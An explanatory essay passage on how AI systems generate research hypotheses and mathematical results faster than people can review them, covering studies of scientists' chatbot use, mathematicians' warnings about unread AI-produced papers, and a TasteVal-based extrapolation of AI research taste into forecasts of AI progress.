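The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. More importantly, the survey didn't measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good. Codreanu acknowledges this in an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, but suspects that many are worth considering. If so, laboratories need more capacity. But a backlog would also grow if AI made it easier to write down weak ideas that sound plausible, and then better judgment would help more than new equipment. About half the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own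 work, which suggests that some of the new hypotheses are fairly obvious.

Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help decide what to test, for example by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how to weight these scores. They might have to choose between a hypothesis that is easy to test but adds little and one that is expensive and uncertain but far more valuable if it is right. That choice takes research taste, so taste becomes more valuable in a laboratory when ideas are easy to generate.

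For now, scientists make much of that choice themselves. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. After about a third of their requests, they followed up by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its work. These were people using a chatbot, so the figures don't show how much supervision an autonomous agent would need.

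### How many ideas people discard

Human researchers also have many more bad ideas than good ones. Olah estimates that they have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so their hit rate would be a few per cent at most even if every idea they tried worked. But people usually discard their bad ideas before anyone else sees them. A mathematician might have 100 ideas, write up two and get one published. Only 1% of her ideas succeeded, but referees did just two reviews per accepted result, compared with ten for the system that costs $2,050 per result.

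Like human researchers, AI systems discard ideas before presenting one. A reasoning model may drop dozens of approaches before it answers, and published hit rates count only the answer. A fair comparison between people and AI systems would start counting at the same point for both, such as when either asks someone else to look at a claim.

Hardly any data exist for the human side of such a comparison. *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?* (Tregoning, 2026) points out that scientific papers present research as a planned, linear process and leave out the messy creative part. As a result, there is usually no record of abandoned ideas. Journals and funding agencies know how many submissions they reject, but authors have already chosen which ideas to submit. The same problem affects comparisons with published work. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, researchers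 invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to judge hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in those preprints. The scientists' own hypotheses had survived long enough to appear in a preprint, and nobody knows how many others the scientists had dropped.

A few experiments have compared people and models under similar conditions, and they don't suggest that people are far more selective. In the Max Planck study of ideas for joint projects, group leaders rated ideas from PhD students and from GPT-5.2 about equally. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better than the best experts while running about half as many experiments. Published conjectures can be unreliable too, judging by the many counterexamples that models proposed in OpenConjecture, although no expert checked those counterexamples.

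None of these comparisons gives a human hit rate for research as a whole. The PhD students had far less time than they would spend on a real project, and the experts in *TasteVal* received their problems from someone else. So the claim that AI systems waste more ideas than people do is largely untested. The claim that AI systems leave more of the work of sorting good ideas from bad to other people is easier to defend.

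Volume also matters, because a person with poor judgment can write only so many papers, while an AI system can run as thousands of copies. Even if the system were as selective as a good mathematician, submitting a thousand times as many papers would require a thousand times as many referees.

### Mathematics that outruns its readers

In August 2026 Litt gave a talk at OpenAI about a future in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics but progress stalls anyway. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) presents this as a future to avoid, not a prediction. The scenario starts from trends mathematicians are already seeing, including a rapid rise in the number of combinatorics papers posted each week. Litt says it is less clear how much of this extra work is correct, interesting or closely read.

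Mathematicians build careers by proving theorems and publishing papers, so Litt expects the best career strategy to become "playing the slot machine for conjectures". An AI agent can pick the conjectures, settle them and check the answers. Someone who cares about correctness can already produce several short papers a day this way, and someone who doesn't can produce many more. In Litt's account, nobody reads much of this work, not even the person whose name is on it.

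A high hit rate wouldn't solve this problem. Litt notes that different groups and models seem to be solving the same problems. Three groups proved Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously, with very similar arguments. After Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an internal OpenAI model reproduced the result. Each would count as a hit, but the later ones added little to mathematics beyond evidence that another model could do it.

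Litt doubts that people will have to keep checking whether formal statements match the intended mathematics, because he sees no reason that models won't learn to do it well. If he is right, the formula's review term could fall close to zero, even for the parts that now need experts. But the formula leaves out the work of understanding a result after it has been accepted. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a machine that can write beautiful explanations, identify what mathematicians find interesting and pose fundamental new questions. Such a machine would have excellent research taste and could work alone. Litt argues that it still wouldn't produce human understanding by itself, so people who value understanding would need more mathematicians.

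Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent mathematical result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no human help. If one system produced a result every hour, a mathematician who read one a day would fall 23 further behind every day. Like Tao, they warn that successes alone don't show how many attempts failed.

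They expect people will still be needed to formulate questions and decide which come first, even if human help with the research stops making much difference. They concede that AI may eventually become better at this too. Litt thinks models are arguably still worse than people at asking questions and building theories, but he advises against reorganising the profession around that gap, because models improve much faster than universities change. All three base their long-term case for mathematicians on human understanding, so the case doesn't depend on machines having bad taste.

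Etingof and Gerovitch also propose that universities give more weight to talks, discussions and oral examinations in hiring, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. Morris (2026), in *Let’s stop writing papers…*, wants mathematicians to move away from writing journal papers and towards a wider range of work. Changes like these could reduce how many results people submit only to advance their careers. That would leave referees more time for other submissions, though it wouldn't help a system identify its own best results.

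### From *TasteVal* to a forecast of AI progress

AI research is a likely place for autonomous work because a program can often score an experiment, so checking can take little effort. Some forecasts of AI progress depend on how quickly models' research taste improves, and until *TasteVal*, forecasters had to set that rate by expert judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate into two existing forecasting models, but they call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

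They first compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points gained on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before.

The AI Futures Model simulates how quickly AI will improve once it can do all of the coding for AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn started with forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, under which taste doubles about every 8 points, and changed the 8 to 4.6. In 10,000 simulations, this raised the share that ended in a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In that outcome, better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

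The other model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, concerns when AI could keep speeding up algorithmic progress by itself. The model requires research effort to grow by about 17% for every ECI point, but reported gains suggest only about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if better taste doubled the productivity of experimental computing every 4.6 points, a gain of about 16% per point, that would be enough under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

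That calculation assumes a laboratory with no human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself under only about half of those assumptions, and under none if experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The need for human reviewers could therefore greatly change the forecast, even if models design excellent experiments.

Both calculations also assume that taste improves as quickly in frontier AI research as it does on *TasteVal*. The models don't have to be equally good at both. If a model's compute multiplier in frontier research were always half its multiplier on *TasteVal*, the frontier multiplier would still double just as often, so the forecast rate would be the same. The forecast would be wrong if taste improved more slowly in frontier research.

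Jaffe and Sherburn's test with hidden scores offers little reassurance. The older and newer models lost a similar share of their multipliers, so there was no sign that progress is slower without a clear score, but two models are far too few to rule it out. The tasks were also small and quick to score. At a frontier laboratory, testing an idea may take a huge training run, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. A researcher there gets fewer chances to learn from mistakes, so skill at using quick feedback may be worth less.

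The AI Futures calculation also assumes that the parts of taste *TasteVal* doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as the parts it does. Jaffe and Sherburn say their results are upper bounds if the unmeasured parts improve more slowly. The abilities they measured also improve at different rates. On the current trend, models would take until about October 2030 to close 90% of the gap in predicting experimental results, nearly two years after the median date for superintelligence in the revised simulation. Models may not need that ability to do good research, but the difference in rates is a reason to doubt that every part of taste will improve as fast as the compute multiplier.

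Progress could also turn out faster than the trend, because companies may not yet be training models specifically for experimental taste.

The measurement is also too imprecise to settle the question. The 95% interval for the doubling rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes the value of about 8 that Jaffe and Sherburn replaced.
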